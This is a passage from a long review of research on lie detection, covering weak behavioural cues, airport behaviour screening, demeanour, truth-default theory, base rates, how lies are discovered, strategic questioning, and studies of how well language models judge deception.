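If judges weighted the cues perfectly, accuracy would rise only from .21 to .23. If they were also perfectly consistent, it would reach .36, the most that these cues allow. In studies of other kinds of judgment, such as medicine and weather forecasting, cues typically predict the outcome with a correlation of .80. If cues to deception were that predictive, judges who were just as imperfect in their weighting and consistency would reach an accuracy of .47.

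The .93 is uncertain because Hartwig and Bond could not measure G directly. They calculated it from the other three numbers, which came from different sets of studies, and assumed that whatever the cues failed to explain about lying was unrelated to whatever they failed to explain about judgments. When they relaxed that assumption, using values typical of other fields, G fell to between .73 and .86. Even at the bottom of that range, correcting people's use of cues would raise accuracy only to about .27, so the shortage of good cues limits accuracy much more than false beliefs about cues do.

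False beliefs do matter when someone wants to look like a liar. Zhou, Jenkins and Zhu (2023), in *An Honest Joker reveals stereotypical beliefs about the face of deception*, filmed 40 Chinese students playing a card game in which a player tells an opponent that a card is safe to take. Sometimes this was true and the player wanted to be believed, sometimes it was a lie, and sometimes it was true but the player wanted the opponent to suspect a lie. Players who were pretending to lie put on a longer and more intense performance, which included looking away and did not match the faces of real liars. Zhou and colleagues also report that real liars showed some facial changes without knowing it, which is some evidence for leakage. However, they detected these changes with software that scored facial movements, and the players had thought about their expressions beforehand.

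### Whether combining cues does better

Researchers who still believe in cues can reply that people judge speakers by several cues at once. Weak cues might be useful together, as the formulas that Hartwig and Bond reviewed in 2014 suggest. Their figure of nearly 70% already includes a correction for testing formulas on the messages used to build them. The raw correlation between predicted and actual lying was .52, equivalent to about 73% accuracy. They reduced it to .42, or 68%, to estimate how a formula would do with new messages.

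Levine was not persuaded. In these studies, the best single cue had an average correlation with lying of .43, so it accounted for most of the combined cues' predictive power. Yet no cue comes close to .43 when researchers average its results across many studies. Levine concluded that almost every experiment contains a strong cue, but a different one each time. If he is right, Hartwig and Bond's correction is too small. It estimates how well a formula would work on new messages from the same sort of people in the same sort of situation, but a formula for general use would have to work on new people in new situations, where a cue might vanish or reverse.

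*A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 25 years of attempts to detect lies by computer from the words of written and transcribed statements. Across 3,653 classifiers, programs that sort statements into lies and truths, average accuracy was 74.4%. Large language models were about one percentage point less accurate than simple statistical methods. Methods in which people code statements by hand reach 70 or 71%, so Loconte and colleagues suspect that accuracy has a ceiling of 70 to 75% that better software will not raise.

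Classifiers were about five points less accurate on average when tested on a different dataset from the one used to train them. In some earlier studies, accuracy fell to chance, for example when researchers trained a classifier on lies about opinions and tested it on lies about intentions.

Even the 74.4% figure is probably too high. Only about one report in eight used statements whose truth the researchers could fully verify. The most popular data consisted of hotel reviews, with genuine ones from TripAdvisor and fake ones from paid online workers, so a program could succeed by telling the two groups of writers apart rather than by detecting lies. After adjusting for other features of the studies, Loconte and colleagues estimated 80.5% accuracy for online experiments and 62.0% for experiments in person, though the second figure is very uncertain.

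Words contain information about lying, and a program can extract more of it than an unaided listener does. None of this evidence shows that a listener could do the same during a conversation, or that the face contains this information. Loconte and colleagues left out facial, vocal and bodily signals, and Hartwig and Bond found that the mix of visible, vocal and verbal cues made no significant difference.

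### Behaviour detection at airports

Starting in 2007, the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens airport passengers, tried cue-based detection on a very large scale. It stationed officers across the country to watch travellers for signs of stress, fear or deception. Officers who saw enough signs questioned the passenger or arranged a closer search.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2013 that the TSA had spent about $900 million on the programme without showing that it worked. It recommended limiting the funding until the TSA had scientific evidence. The TSA then revised its list of signs, and in 2017 the auditors found that it had no valid evidence for 28 of the 36 on the new list. The TSA had copies of both Bond and DePaulo's review and *Why Do Lie Catchers Fail* in its files, some of which the American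 Civil Liberties Union has put online.

These audits examined the evidence behind the programme and did not directly measure how many dangerous passengers it missed. A 2014 experiment by Thomas Ormerod and Coral Dando came closer. As Levine recounts, security agents at international airports spent two weeks learning either to spot suspicious signs or to talk to passengers and test what they said. The researchers sent mock passengers with false stories through screening. Agents who looked for suspicious signs caught 3% of the mock passengers, and agents who used the conversational method caught about two-thirds.

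Behaviour is especially hard to rely on at airports because almost everyone is innocent. If officers could match the best statistical formulas, they would classify 70% of both honest and dishonest passengers correctly. Among 100,000 passengers, including one planning an attack, they would flag about 30,000 innocent people and have a 30% chance of missing the attacker.

### AI models as judges

Language models that process video and sound offer another test of whether useful signs exist, since they might detect what people overlook. In *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, Markowitz and Levine (2025) ran 12 studies in which gemini-1.5-flash, a small Google model from 2024, judged recordings of people. It did best on statements about friends, where it was right 57.7% of the time and judged 71.7% of statements honest. When people denied cheating in interviews,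 it labeled more than three-quarters of them liars. On one set of interviews that human judges classify with over 70% accuracy, its accuracy fell to 15.9% when the researchers used a realistic proportion of liars.

That last figure mainly reflects a bias toward judging people to be lying. If most people in a set are honest, a judge who accuses nearly everyone will usually be wrong. *Can AI tell when someone's lying?*, a Michigan State University news article (Higley, 2025), gives separate figures for one of the studies, in which the model correctly identified 85.8% of lies and 19.5% of truths. Those rates give a d' of about 0.21, so the model told lies from truths about as well as the average human judge, whose d' is 0.20. Its criterion, c, was about −0.97, which is a strong bias toward judging people to be lying, while the human figure of 0.18 is a mild bias toward believing them.

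Newer models have not clearly done better. *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (Markowitz and Levine, 2026) tested whether a theory of deception would help models detect lies. Four models (gpt-4o, claude-sonnet-4-6, llama3 and deepseek-v4-flash) judged 700 written or transcribed statements, half of them lies. In each run, the model received the main principles of one of seven theories, and in half of the runs it also received relevant passages from that theory's most important publications. The average accuracy over 39,200 judgments was 54.6%, and the extra passages did not change accuracy.

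The choice of theory greatly affected the models' bias but had little effect on their accuracy, which ranged from 51% to 59%. Models believed 32% of statements when they used the verifiability approach, which says that liars avoid details someone could check, and 88% when they used Levine's own truth-default theory, which says that people are mostly honest and mostly believe one another. In most cases the models couldn't tell whether a statement was a lie, and the theory gave them a default answer.

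This was not a fair test of leakage theory, because transcripts leave out facial expressions. Two of the four models also date from 2024, and the strongest models of late 2026 may do better. Some studies have already reported higher scores. In one cited by Markowitz and Levine, gpt-4o scored nearly 80% on transcripts of real trials, but only slightly above chance on hotel reviews and opinions about friends. However, Loconte and colleagues point out that researchers may infer who lied in court from the verdict, in which case a model can score well by matching the verdict.

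### Speakers who look honest

Judges often agree about whom to believe, so if lies barely show, they must be responding to something else. Levine (2022), in *Content, context, cues, and demeanor in deception detection*, distinguishes a cue, a specific behaviour that someone could count or time, from demeanour, the impression that many cues create together. People who speak fluently also tend to look relaxed and sound friendly, and listeners perceive these cues together. This is why Levine dislikes analyses that treat every cue separately.

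He and his colleagues tested the influence of demeanour in a series of experiments published in 2011. They first found out which senders people generally believed, whether or not those senders were lying. They then put together matched sets of recordings, in which the truth-tellers looked honest and the liars looked dishonest, and mismatched sets, in which it was the other way round. Judges did well with the matched sets and badly with the mismatched ones, and in one experiment the type of set explained 98% of the variation in accuracy. The difference came from the researchers' choice of recordings, not from the judges' skill.

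The team also identified 11 behaviours and impressions that affect how honest a speaker looks. People seem sincere when they act confident and friendly, engage in the conversation and give plausible explanations, and insincere when they avoid eye contact, hesitate, fidget or sound unsure. According to Levine, the effect holds across audiences and even cultures.

Other researchers have also found that verdicts depend more on the speaker than on the judge. In the two studies reported in *It's the deceiver, not the receiver*, judges assessed speakers in a foreign language and in their own. In both cases, the judges differed little in ability, and the speakers' attributes better predicted the results.

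Looking honest is slightly related to being honest. Levine himself notes that four of the five most informative indicators in DePaulo's meta-analysis were general impressions, such as seeming nervous or uncertain. Hartwig and Bond found that liars seemed somewhat less friendly (r = −.18) and less cooperative (r = −.32), although only a few studies had measured either. A pleasant manner may be slightly better evidence of honesty than any single gesture. But people differ so much in their usual manner that the small change caused by lying is hard to detect.

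This can make honest people with an unusual manner seem dishonest. Levine cites research suggesting that autistic adults may strike others as deceptive when they are telling the truth. He adds that he himself has no visual memory, so he cannot describe in visual detail something he has really seen. An interviewer who had learned that liars give few details might wrongly conclude that he was lying.

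Demeanour may also explain why experiments on lie detection sometimes contradict each other. Mariëlle Stel and colleagues reported in 2020 that people put in a distrustful frame of mind rated truth-tellers as more deceitful than liars, by 0.89 standard deviations in one experiment and 2.09 in another. They thought distrust made people rely more on false beliefs about cues. Levine (2021), in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, objected that this could not produce such a large effect. Gaze aversion and fidgeting are useless as signs of lying, so a judge who relies on them should end up near chance, not far below it. He suspected that the experiments happened to include honest people who looked shifty and liars who looked sincere.

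Stel and van Dijk (2021), in *Response*, stood by their explanation, citing earlier evidence that distrust makes people think more consciously and that conscious thinking can make them worse at detecting lies. An experiment with many more senders could settle the matter, because a few misleading senders would have little influence on the average.

### Trusted faces and voices

Some of what makes a speaker look honest is beyond the speaker's control. In Hartwig and Bond's 2011 analysis, adults with a "baby face", meaning features that resemble a child's, aroused less suspicion (r = −.37, from 14 samples with 1,441 senders). So did attractive people (r = −.25), although attractiveness had almost no correlation with lying (r = −.02). A pleasant face and a pleasant voice reduced suspicion even more (see the table above), and they had little connection with lying either.

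Deliberate behaviour can produce the same effects. In 12 samples, researchers asked senders to act out typical nonverbal signs of lying, and judges became more suspicious of them (r = .38). Since the experimenters chose who would behave this way, the behaviour itself must have caused the suspicion. Presumably, a person can gain trust by learning to suppress those signs, and a designer can make a machine more trusted by giving it a calm and friendly manner.

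Computer-generated faces can look trustworthy too. In 2022 Sophie Nightingale and Hany Farid asked people to rate the trustworthiness of real and computer-generated faces on a seven-point scale. The synthetic faces averaged 4.82 and the real ones 4.48. Nightingale and Farid suggested that synthetic faces may seem more trustworthy because they look more like the average face. The difference was small, and the study used still pictures from a type of generator that is now old. But it does show that people can find a face trustworthy even when it doesn't belong to a real person with a history of honest behaviour.

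### A few transparent liars

Demeanour reveals little about honesty, yet people still do better than chance at telling lies from truth. Levine's *Deception and Deception Detection* attributes this to a small proportion of people who are terrible liars and usually give themselves away. Everyone else lies well enough that judges can only guess.

The average results make it possible to estimate how many such liars there would have to be. Judges believe 61% of truths, so they wrongly doubt 39%. Suppose that a share t of liars always give themselves away, and that the others seem exactly as honest as people telling the truth. Judges will then catch all of the first group and 39% of the second:

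lie accuracy = t + 0.39(1 − t)

Since lie accuracy is 47%:

0.47 = 0.39 + 0.61t

t = 0.08 / 0.61 ≈ 0.13

About one liar in eight would be transparent. The calculation also shows that it is misleading to say people catch 47% of lies. Out of 100 lies, judges would catch 13 because something gave the liar away. They would catch another 34 only because they doubt 39% of all other statements, whether true or false.

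When half the messages are lies, overall accuracy under this account is 0.5 + 0.305t. With t at 0.13, accuracy is 54%. It would reach 60% only if about a third of liars were transparent, which helps explain why average scores stay close to chance in such different experiments.

The arithmetic is consistent with Levine's account but doesn't prove it, because the signal-detection model described earlier produces the same two percentages. In that model, every lie looks very slightly more suspicious than the same statement would if it were true, and nobody is transparent. To choose between the two, researchers have to look at how often judges catch individual liars. If Levine's account is right, judges will catch a few liars nearly every time and do no better than guess with the rest.

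*Is It the Judge, the Sender, or Just the Individual Message?* reports such a test, based on more than 45,000 judgments. Earlier researchers had often recorded only one message from each sender, so they could not tell whether someone was a bad liar or had just told one lie badly. This time each sender provided several messages. Differences in how easy individual messages were to judge accounted for 21% of the variation, but senders did not differ in any general way. People whose lies were easy to detect did not tell truths that were equally easy to recognise. This fits the idea of demeanour well, since someone who looks dishonest will be easy to judge when lying and hard to judge when honest.

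The result is evidence against the idea that some people are transparent in general, but some individual lies may still be transparent. A normally convincing person may be caught off guard by a question or invent a story that makes no sense. The calculation also works if t is the share of lies that are transparent instead of the share of liars who are. Either way, a listener would have nothing to notice in about seven of every eight lies.

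## Why people believe by default and how lies come to light

### Truth-default theory

People who judge messages in lie-detection experiments know that some of them are lies. In everyday conversation people get no such warning, and Timothy Levine thinks the possibility of a lie usually doesn't occur to them. This is the central idea of truth-default theory, which he set out in a 2014 article. In a murder appeal, the defence lawyer Richard Targow gave the Supreme Court of California a copy of the article in *Appellant's Second Supplemental Brief* (2020).

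In the 2014 article, Levine defines the truth-default as a passive presumption of honesty. People are in this state when they never consider that a speaker might be lying, and they return to it when they consider a lie but find too little evidence of one. The truth-default could explain truth bias, the measured tendency to judge messages as true, but an experiment that asks people to look for lies takes them out of that state. Levine therefore expects people to believe a far larger share of messages in ordinary life than the roughly 56% that judges typically call true in the laboratory.

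Suppose a car dealer tells a customer that a car has had only one owner. The customer believes this by default, and wonders about it only if something prompts them to, which Levine calls a trigger. The trigger might be an obvious reason for the dealer to lie, a shifty demeanour, a claim the customer knows to be false, or a warning from a friend. If it is strong enough, the customer becomes suspicious, which in this theory means suspending judgment, and looks for evidence. To conclude that the dealer lied, the customer needs evidence such as registration papers that list four owners. If the papers were missing and nothing else turned up, the customer would probably go back to believing the dealer.

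An experiment by Levine and two colleagues shows how much an apparent motive matters. As Graham describes it, students played a quiz for cash with a partner who secretly worked for the researchers. When the experimenter left the room, the partner suggested looking up the answers. An interviewer later asked each student whether they had cheated, and some who had not cheated agreed to record a false confession afterwards. Another 127 people watched 27 of these interviews. They believed 95% of the true confessions and 88% of the false ones, but only 56% of the honest denials and 47% of the dishonest ones. Viewers were about 40 percentage points more likely to believe a confession than a denial, but only nine points more likely to believe an honest denial than a dishonest one. They mostly judged by motive, since a cheat has a reason to deny cheating and an innocent person has little reason to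 confess.

Levine estimates that people detect almost none of the lies they hear when nothing prompts them to think about lying. His favourite example is that participants almost never suspect a research assistant who pretends to be another participant, like the partner in the quiz. In another experiment, people watched one of six video clips, including lectures, political speeches and a wildly implausible satirical news report, and then listed their thoughts. Few of their thoughts concerned deception, except after the satire.

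This evidence supports the theory but does not measure unprompted detection very well. Participants who doubt a partner may be too polite to say so, and those who list their thoughts about a lecture may leave out a passing doubt. The near-zero estimate also comes from situations researchers designed to arouse no suspicion.

Warning people that they may be lied to does not make them good lie detectors. An experiment Levine worked on found that a warning reduced truth bias without removing it. Later work showed that suspicious people catch more lies but wrongly doubt more truths, and the two changes roughly cancel out. In signal detection terms, suspicion shifts the threshold for judging a statement a lie (c) but barely changes the ability to tell lies from truths (d'). Stel and van Dijk object that suspicion is not the same as distrust. A suspicious person is unsure of the speaker's motives,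 while a distrustful person expects them to be bad. In their team's experiments, it was distrust that lowered accuracy, and the researchers induced it subtly by having participants squint.

Levine first thought of truth bias as lazy thinking that caused people to miss lies. In *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, he recalls that he gradually came to the opposite view and dropped "bias" from the theory's name, partly because the word sounded negative. In his essay *When to believe lies*, for the ideas website IAI, he asks readers to imagine a world in which nobody could take honesty for granted. Checking every statement would be an impossible burden, and people would learn very little from one another. So believing by default is useful even if people sometimes miss a lie, and how often they miss one depends on how often others lie.

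### How often people lie

Popular estimates of how often people lie are alarming. In a TED talk on spotting liars, viewed more than 31 million times, the speaker told the audience that they might have heard between 10 and 200 lies that day. The television series *Lie to Me* advertised a figure of three lies in every ten minutes of conversation. Graham traced the second claim to a 2002 experiment in which students talked with a stranger for ten minutes. The researchers told some students to appear likeable and others to appear competent. In those two groups, 40% of students told no lies, and the rest told an average of three.

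In 1996 Bella DePaulo and her colleagues published a more careful estimate. For a week, 77 students and 70 other adults kept diaries of their conversations and recorded every attempt to mislead someone, however small. The students averaged 1.96 lies a day, or about one in every three social interactions. The other adults averaged 0.97, or one in every five. Most of the lies were unplanned and not very serious, and people lied more often for esteem or affection than for money.

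In 2010, Kim Serota, Levine and Franklin Boster asked 1,000 American adults how many lies they had told in the past 24 hours, as part of a survey that also covered household products. The average was 1.65, close to the diary figures, but it was not typical, because most people told few lies or none and a small number told a great many. For example, if seven people out of ten tell no lies in a day and the other three tell three or four each, the average is about one, even though nobody tells exactly one.

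Serota and his colleagues found the same skew when they reanalysed DePaulo's diary data, and later surveys found it in Britain, South Korea and Japan. Levine (2025), in *What's New with Tim (Jan. 2025)*, lists another article that reports it in seven studies from five continents.

All these figures depend on people reporting their own lies honestly. DePaulo's team thought the real rate was somewhat higher than the diaries showed, but probably not by much, since people admitted to about twice as many selfish lies as kind ones. The number of lies per day is also hard to convert into a base rate, because one conversation contains many statements. If one conversation in five includes a lie, far fewer than one statement in five is a lie.

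A customer can't infer how often salespeople lie from a low average rate of lying. Levine's theory implies that rates will vary, because people lie when the truth gets in the way of something they want. In the first version of his quiz experiment, all 96 students who had not cheated said so, while 18 of the 30 who had cheated lied about it. A customer may also be dealing with one of the few people who lie constantly.

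### How the base rate changes accuracy

Hee Sun Park and Levine published a simple model in 2001 that connects the base rate with accuracy. Let p be the share of messages that are true, T the accuracy on truths and L the accuracy on lies. Out of 100 messages, 100p are true, and the judge gets a share T of those right. The other 100(1 − p) are lies, and the judge gets a share L of those right. Adding the two and dividing by 100 gives:

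accuracy = pT + (1 − p)L

With the averages from Bond and DePaulo, T is 0.61 and L is 0.47, so:

accuracy = 0.61p + 0.47(1 − p) = 0.47 + 0.14p

Accuracy therefore rises in a straight line as honesty becomes more common. For comparison, the last column of the table shows the accuracy of someone who believes everything.

| Share of messages that are lies | Average judge | Believes everything |
|---|---|---|
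| 10% | 59.6% | 90% |
| 30% | 56.8% | 70% |
| 50% | 54.0% | 50% |
| 70% | 51.2% | 30% |
| 90% | 48.4% | 10% |

Believing every message and trying to tell lies from truths are equally accurate when p, the share of messages that are true, equals 0.47 + 0.14p, which makes p about 0.55. If fewer than about 45% of messages are lies, a person who believes everything will be right more often than the average judge. When lies are rare, most of the judge's doubts are wrong. If a tenth of messages are lies, the judge will correctly doubt 4.7 lies in every 100 messages and wrongly doubt 35.1 truths, so only about 12% of the doubts will be justified.

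The 54% figure thus depends a good deal on the researchers having made half the messages lies. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalyses Bond and DePaulo's data using truth-default theory. It focuses on truth bias, the veracity effect (Levine's term for how accuracy depends on whether a message is true), and the consequences of the 50–50 split.

The model also assumes that T and L stay the same whatever the base rate. That is reasonable for judges who don't know how many messages are lies, but people who keep catching a speaker lying will presumably start to doubt that speaker.

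Accuracy is an incomplete measure because it treats all mistakes as equally bad. If a tenth of messages are lies and the listener has no other information, believing is the better policy as long as falling for a lie does less than nine times the harm of doubting a truth. That is nearly always the case in small talk, but it may not be when a stranger calls to ask for a bank password. Levine himself says that trust helps where most people are honest and a lie would do little harm, and that suspicion helps where lies are common or very damaging.

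These calculations bear on a dispute in philosophy. Elizabeth Fricker argues that listeners must constantly monitor speakers for signs of insincerity, because false statements are common enough that listeners who didn't would often be deceived. Graham replies that lying is much rarer than she assumes and that the signs are too weak to help. With lies rare and the signs weak, monitoring a speaker's manner would produce mostly false alarms.

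Fricker could still ask what keeps people honest. If nobody ever checked what others said, liars would gain more, lying would probably become more common, and believing by default would no longer work well. The low rate of lying may therefore depend on people's fear of being found out later, even if nobody can see a lie in their faces.

### Epistemic vigilance

Some researchers think people are more careful than Levine's theory suggests. In 2010 Dan Sperber, Hugo Mercier and several colleagues argued that humans could not have come to depend so heavily on communication without some defence against misinformation, which they called epistemic vigilance. It covers the source, such as whether the speaker is competent and means the listener well, and the content, such as whether a claim fits what the listener already believes. They compared it to walking down a busy street, where pedestrians trust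 one another not to collide but still pay some attention to where everyone is going.

Mercier developed the argument in his 2020 book *Not Born Yesterday*. He accepts that people can't read lies from faces but thinks this matters little, because vigilance has never depended on that ability. He argues that people are more likely to be too stubborn than too gullible, since they tend to reject claims that conflict with their beliefs unless a good argument or a trusted source supports them.

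Research on children fits this account. Street (2015), in *ALIED*, cites studies in which children as young as four used better information about a speaker or claim when they had it, rather than simply believing or disbelieving everyone. Adults can be sceptical too. *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* cites a meta-analysis of more than 190,000 people, who rejected true information more often than they accepted false information. This looks like the reverse of truth bias, but judging information online is very different from listening to someone in person, and rejecting a lot of true information isn't a sign of good judgment.

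Levine's theory already includes some of what Sperber and Mercier describe. An implausible claim or a speaker's obvious motive can trigger suspicion, but the listener has to notice it. The remaining disagreement is about whether people check statements before a trigger appears. Levine thinks they usually accept statements passively, while Sperber and his colleagues think they check at a low level all the time.

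### Truth bias as an informed guess

The psychologist Chris Street offers another alternative, the adaptive lie detector account. He distinguishes information about a particular statement, such as a confession or an inconsistency, from general knowledge that applies to many statements, such as "salespeople often lie to me". People use information about the statement when it is good, but it is usually poor, so they fall back on general knowledge and guess. Most people have learned that others are mostly honest, so they usually guess that a statement is true. Street argues that they would guess it was false just as easily in a setting where they expected lies.

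Street's evidence includes an experiment in which judges who had to choose between "lie" and "truth" showed a truth bias. The bias shrank when judges could also say they were unsure, which suggests that some of the "truth" answers were guesses. Police officers, who expect people to lie to them, can show a bias towards disbelief. Street also cites findings that people can disbelieve as quickly as they believe, and that suspicious people do not become more trusting when a second task distracts them. If belief were automatic and doubt took extra work, the distraction should have made them believe more.

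*The Source of the Truth Bias* reports four experiments. In the first three, changes in truth bias did not depend on how much time judges had to think. The fourth suggested that judges believe statements that seem internally consistent, which would make truth bias partly a response to what the speaker says.

Street's main complaint about truth-default theory is that its list of triggers is open-ended. If anything that leads someone to suspect a lie counts as a trigger, no case of suspicion can count as evidence against the theory. His own account also has gaps. It does not explain how people combine different kinds of general knowledge, such as the beliefs that most people are honest and that this salesman is not. People also fail to use the best information consistently. In the experiment on the sender's incentives, judges who knew the incentives were almost perfectly accurate, but accuracy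 fell to just under 80% when judges could also see the sender's behaviour.

### What would separate the theories

Street and Levine disagree about what should happen when people expect lies. Imagine judges who expect most speakers to lie and whose accuracy figures are therefore the reverse of the usual ones, with 47% of truths and 61% of lies correct. Putting these into the Park–Levine formula gives:

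accuracy = 0.47p + 0.61(1 − p) = 0.61 − 0.14p

Accuracy now rises as lies become more common, reaching 59.6% when 90% of messages are lies. Truth-default theory predicts that accuracy will normally fall as lies become more common, but Street predicts that it will rise whenever people expect lies and have little other information. Levine says he has never seen a bias towards disbelief in his own data, even when his participants had good reason to be suspicious. Other researchers have found one, so the disagreement may be due to differences in how strongly people in each experiment expected lies.

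Most existing experiments can't settle the matter because they ask people to judge honesty, and in Levine's terms that question is itself a trigger. Street's findings about speed and distraction are hard to reconcile with the psychologist Daniel Gilbert's argument that people must believe a statement before they can reject it. They are less of a problem for Levine's main claim, which is about people who are not thinking about lies. They challenge his view that suspicion takes effort more directly. *Five Reasons Why I Am Skeptical That Indirect or Unconscious Lie Detection* argues that, if Gilbert and Levine are right, disbelief requires deliberate thought, and Street's evidence suggests that it sometimes doesn't.

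A better test would not mention honesty. Researchers could have people buy goods in a game and record how often they pay a small fee to check a seller's claim. The researchers would vary how often sellers lie, how plausible their claims are and what they stand to gain. If Street is right, buyers who have learned that sellers often lie should check more, even when the current seller gives no cause for concern. Sperber and Mercier would expect buyers to check implausible claims and self-interested sellers most, even when distracted. Levine would expect little checking until something specific aroused suspicion, and distracted buyers should miss such cues. The predictions overlap, so no single result would rule out two of the theories.

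Levine and Street have since compared their accounts in *Lie–truth judgments* (2024). For someone listening to a persuader, the theories differ less than the debate suggests, because none of them makes the speaker's face or voice the main protection against deception. A customer is safer if they know something about the product, the seller's interests or how honest people in that trade usually are.

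### Truth bias in language models

Language models can also show a truth bias. Markowitz and Hancock (2024), in *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans*, collected nearly 1,000 judgments from people and models, using several prompts. People were right 50 to 53% of the time. They judged 59 to 64% of the messages true, while the models judged 67 to 99% true. A model at the top of that range will miss nearly every lie. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, also failed to suspect deception when the researchers did not ask about it, much as Levine expects of people.

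Markowitz and Levine later found that AI models could also lean strongly towards disbelief. In their experiment with different theories of deception, giving models the principles of truth-default theory made them more trusting with almost every set of statements. Extra passages on the verifiability approach made a model more suspicious with four of the five sets and more trusting with the fifth.

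*Reasoning Isn't Enough* (2025) found less truth bias in models that reason in intermediate steps before answering, such as OpenAI's o3, than in models that answer directly. It suggests that the extra steps interrupt a tendency to accept statements as true. That may be right for models, but *The Source of the Truth Bias* did not support the similar idea that people become less trusting because they have more time to think. A model with less truth bias is also not necessarily better at detecting lies, because it may doubt more true statements as well as more false ones.

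People and models behave similarly here, but possibly for different reasons. Levine attributes the human default to the benefits of cooperation, while a language model's answers may simply reflect its training and the prompt's wording. People's trust in what models tell them is a separate matter. *Automated Trust* (Levine, 2026) begins with students who used references that AI had made up.

### How people discover lies

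If people can't see lies in a speaker's face and mostly aren't looking, they must find out in some other way. In 2002 Park, Levine and three colleagues asked 202 American students to recall the last time they had discovered that someone had lied to them, and how they found out. Eight could not think of an example. Graham gives the main answers from the rest:

| How the student found out | Share of lies |
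|---|---|
| Someone else told them | 32% |
| A combination of methods | 31% |
| Physical evidence | 18% |
| The liar confessed | 14% |
| The liar's behaviour | 2% |

A student might hear from a friend that someone who had claimed to be ill was at the county fair, or find cigarette ends in the car of someone who had supposedly given up smoking. About 4% of the lies came to light within an hour and another 21% within a day, but many took weeks or months. Only three students, 1.5% of the total, used the way the liar spoke or behaved to catch a lie as it was told.

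Jaume Masip and Carmen Herrero later put the same questions to 22 police officers and 22 other people in Spain. Their answers were similar, though the police had mostly heard lies from strangers and the others from people they knew well. Masip and Herrero had also asked everyone beforehand how lies can be detected. Both groups mentioned behaviour more than twice as often as all other methods combined, even though they had discovered real lies mainly by those other methods. Nuria Sanchez lists three further replications of the 2002 result.

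These studies are good evidence that people seldom discover lies by watching the speaker, but the exact percentages are less reliable. Students chose which lies to report and may have remembered dramatic discoveries best. The "combination" answers could include cases where odd behaviour made someone suspicious enough to look for evidence. The researchers also warned against relying on the precise figures.

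The method also misses every lie that nobody discovered. DePaulo's diaries include some of these lies, because the liars themselves kept the records. At the end of the week, only about 23% of the students and 15% of the other adults said that their lie had been discovered. Some liars will have been wrong about this, since people who see through a lie often say nothing. Still, most everyday lies seem to succeed, at least for several days.

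Discovering a lie therefore protects people mainly after they have acted on it. A customer who learns a week after buying a phone that the salesman lied can demand a refund, complain or warn other customers. The salesman's fear of this may keep him honest.

### Asking better questions

People can sometimes uncover a lie sooner by getting the speaker to say something that can be checked. Levine's 2014 article distinguishes coherence, whether a story is consistent with itself, from correspondence, whether it agrees with outside facts. Correspondence is usually the better test, because a liar can prepare a consistent story.

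A listener needs some context to use either test. Street describes research by Pete Blair, Levine and Allison Shaw in which people detected lies about a crime better when they knew where it had happened and what had gone missing, but only if the researchers encouraged them to pay attention to this information. Targow relied on the same idea in his appeal. The trial court had made the defence wait to give its opening statement until the prosecution had presented its case. Targow argued that jurors therefore heard a key prosecution witness without knowing which of her answers they had reason to doubt. He was arguing for his client, and no experiment had tested the claim on that jury, but it shows why a convincing answer can sound different to someone who knows what evidence is coming.

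Interviewers can exploit this through the strategic use of evidence, a technique that Maria Hartwig taught to police trainees. Suppose a camera has recorded a shop worker entering a stockroom from which money later disappeared. The interviewer first asks for an account of the afternoon, then asks whether the worker went anywhere besides the shop floor, and reveals the recording only after hearing the answers. An innocent person will probably mention the stockroom, while a thief who doesn't know about the camera may leave it out or deny going there. Mentioning the recording at once would give a thief the chance to invent an innocent reason for being there.

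The technique creates a difference between liars and truth-tellers, which is why Hartwig's trainees did so much better than people who only watch. But it works only when the interviewer has evidence that the speaker doesn't know about. Honest people also forget things, so a contradiction is a reason to investigate further but doesn't prove guilt.

Levine and his colleagues reported even better results in 2014. An experienced interrogator questioned 33 students who had taken part in the quiz experiment and correctly decided in every case whether they had cheated. Students who watched recordings of these interviews were right 79% of the time. In a second experiment, five other experts conducted 89 interviews and were right in 97.8% of them. A high base rate of honesty cannot explain the experts' scores. About 78% of the roughly 500 students who have played the game told the truth about whether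 they had cheated, so an interviewer who believed every denial and every confession would be right only about 78% of the time.

Aldert Vrij, Christian Meissner and Saul Kassin replied in 2015 that the experiments did not resolve earlier concerns about expert lie detection or false confessions. The task was unusually favourable to the experts. They knew how the game worked, had only one possible offence to ask about, and were questioning students who could admit it without going to prison. They also encouraged liars to confess, and an interviewer who gets a true confession no longer has to decide whether a denial is a lie.

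In a police station, the same pressure can make an innocent person confess. People who watched Levine's earlier quiz interviews believed 88% of the false confessions, so observers are unlikely to recognize that such a confession is false. Expert questioning can reveal far more than a speaker's manner does, but the quiz experiments don't show how often such questioning would produce false confessions when suspects have much more to lose.

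## Reading sincerity in smiles, emotions and intentions

Questioning can expose a lie because the liar has made a claim that someone can check, but insincerity often involves no such claim. Someone who says "I apologise" has apologised even if they feel no remorse, so the sentence can't be false.

Eriksson (2009) writes in *Straight talk* that philosophers most often call words sincere if the speaker is in the state of mind the words express. A promise, for example, is sincere if the speaker intends to keep it. Some philosophers have offered counterexamples, but Eriksson suggests that these may only show that the word "sincerity" has several meanings.

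*Children can discriminate the authenticity of happy but not sad or fearful* distinguishes two kinds of insincere expression. Pretend expressions have no strong feeling behind them, as when someone smiles for a photograph, while masked expressions cover a different feeling, as when someone smiles at a customer they despise. Experiments on pretend smiles may underestimate how well people see through masked ones, because only a masked smile hides a feeling that could leak out.

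A real feeling doesn't guarantee good intentions. A salesman may be delighted to see a customer because he expects to overcharge them. Recognising real smiles would therefore protect people only if real smiles usually came with goodwill.

### Real and posed smiles

To study smiles, researchers typically record some spontaneous smiles and some made on request, then ask judges to tell them apart. *Focusing on Mouth Movement to Improve Genuine Smile Recognition* cites some studies in which judges were right about 55% of the time and others in which the figure was nearly 70%, with large differences between individuals. If half the smiles are real and the judges have no bias, 55% corresponds to a d' of about 0.25, close to the figure for lies, and 70% to about 1.05, which would be a much more useful ability.

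Some of the disagreement may come from how researchers decide which expressions are real. *Expression Authenticity* (Zloteanu and Krumhuber, 2021) distinguishes approaches based on how an expression looks from those based on what caused it. If researchers count a smile as real because it contains certain muscle movements, a judge who looks for those movements will score well even when the smiler felt nothing.

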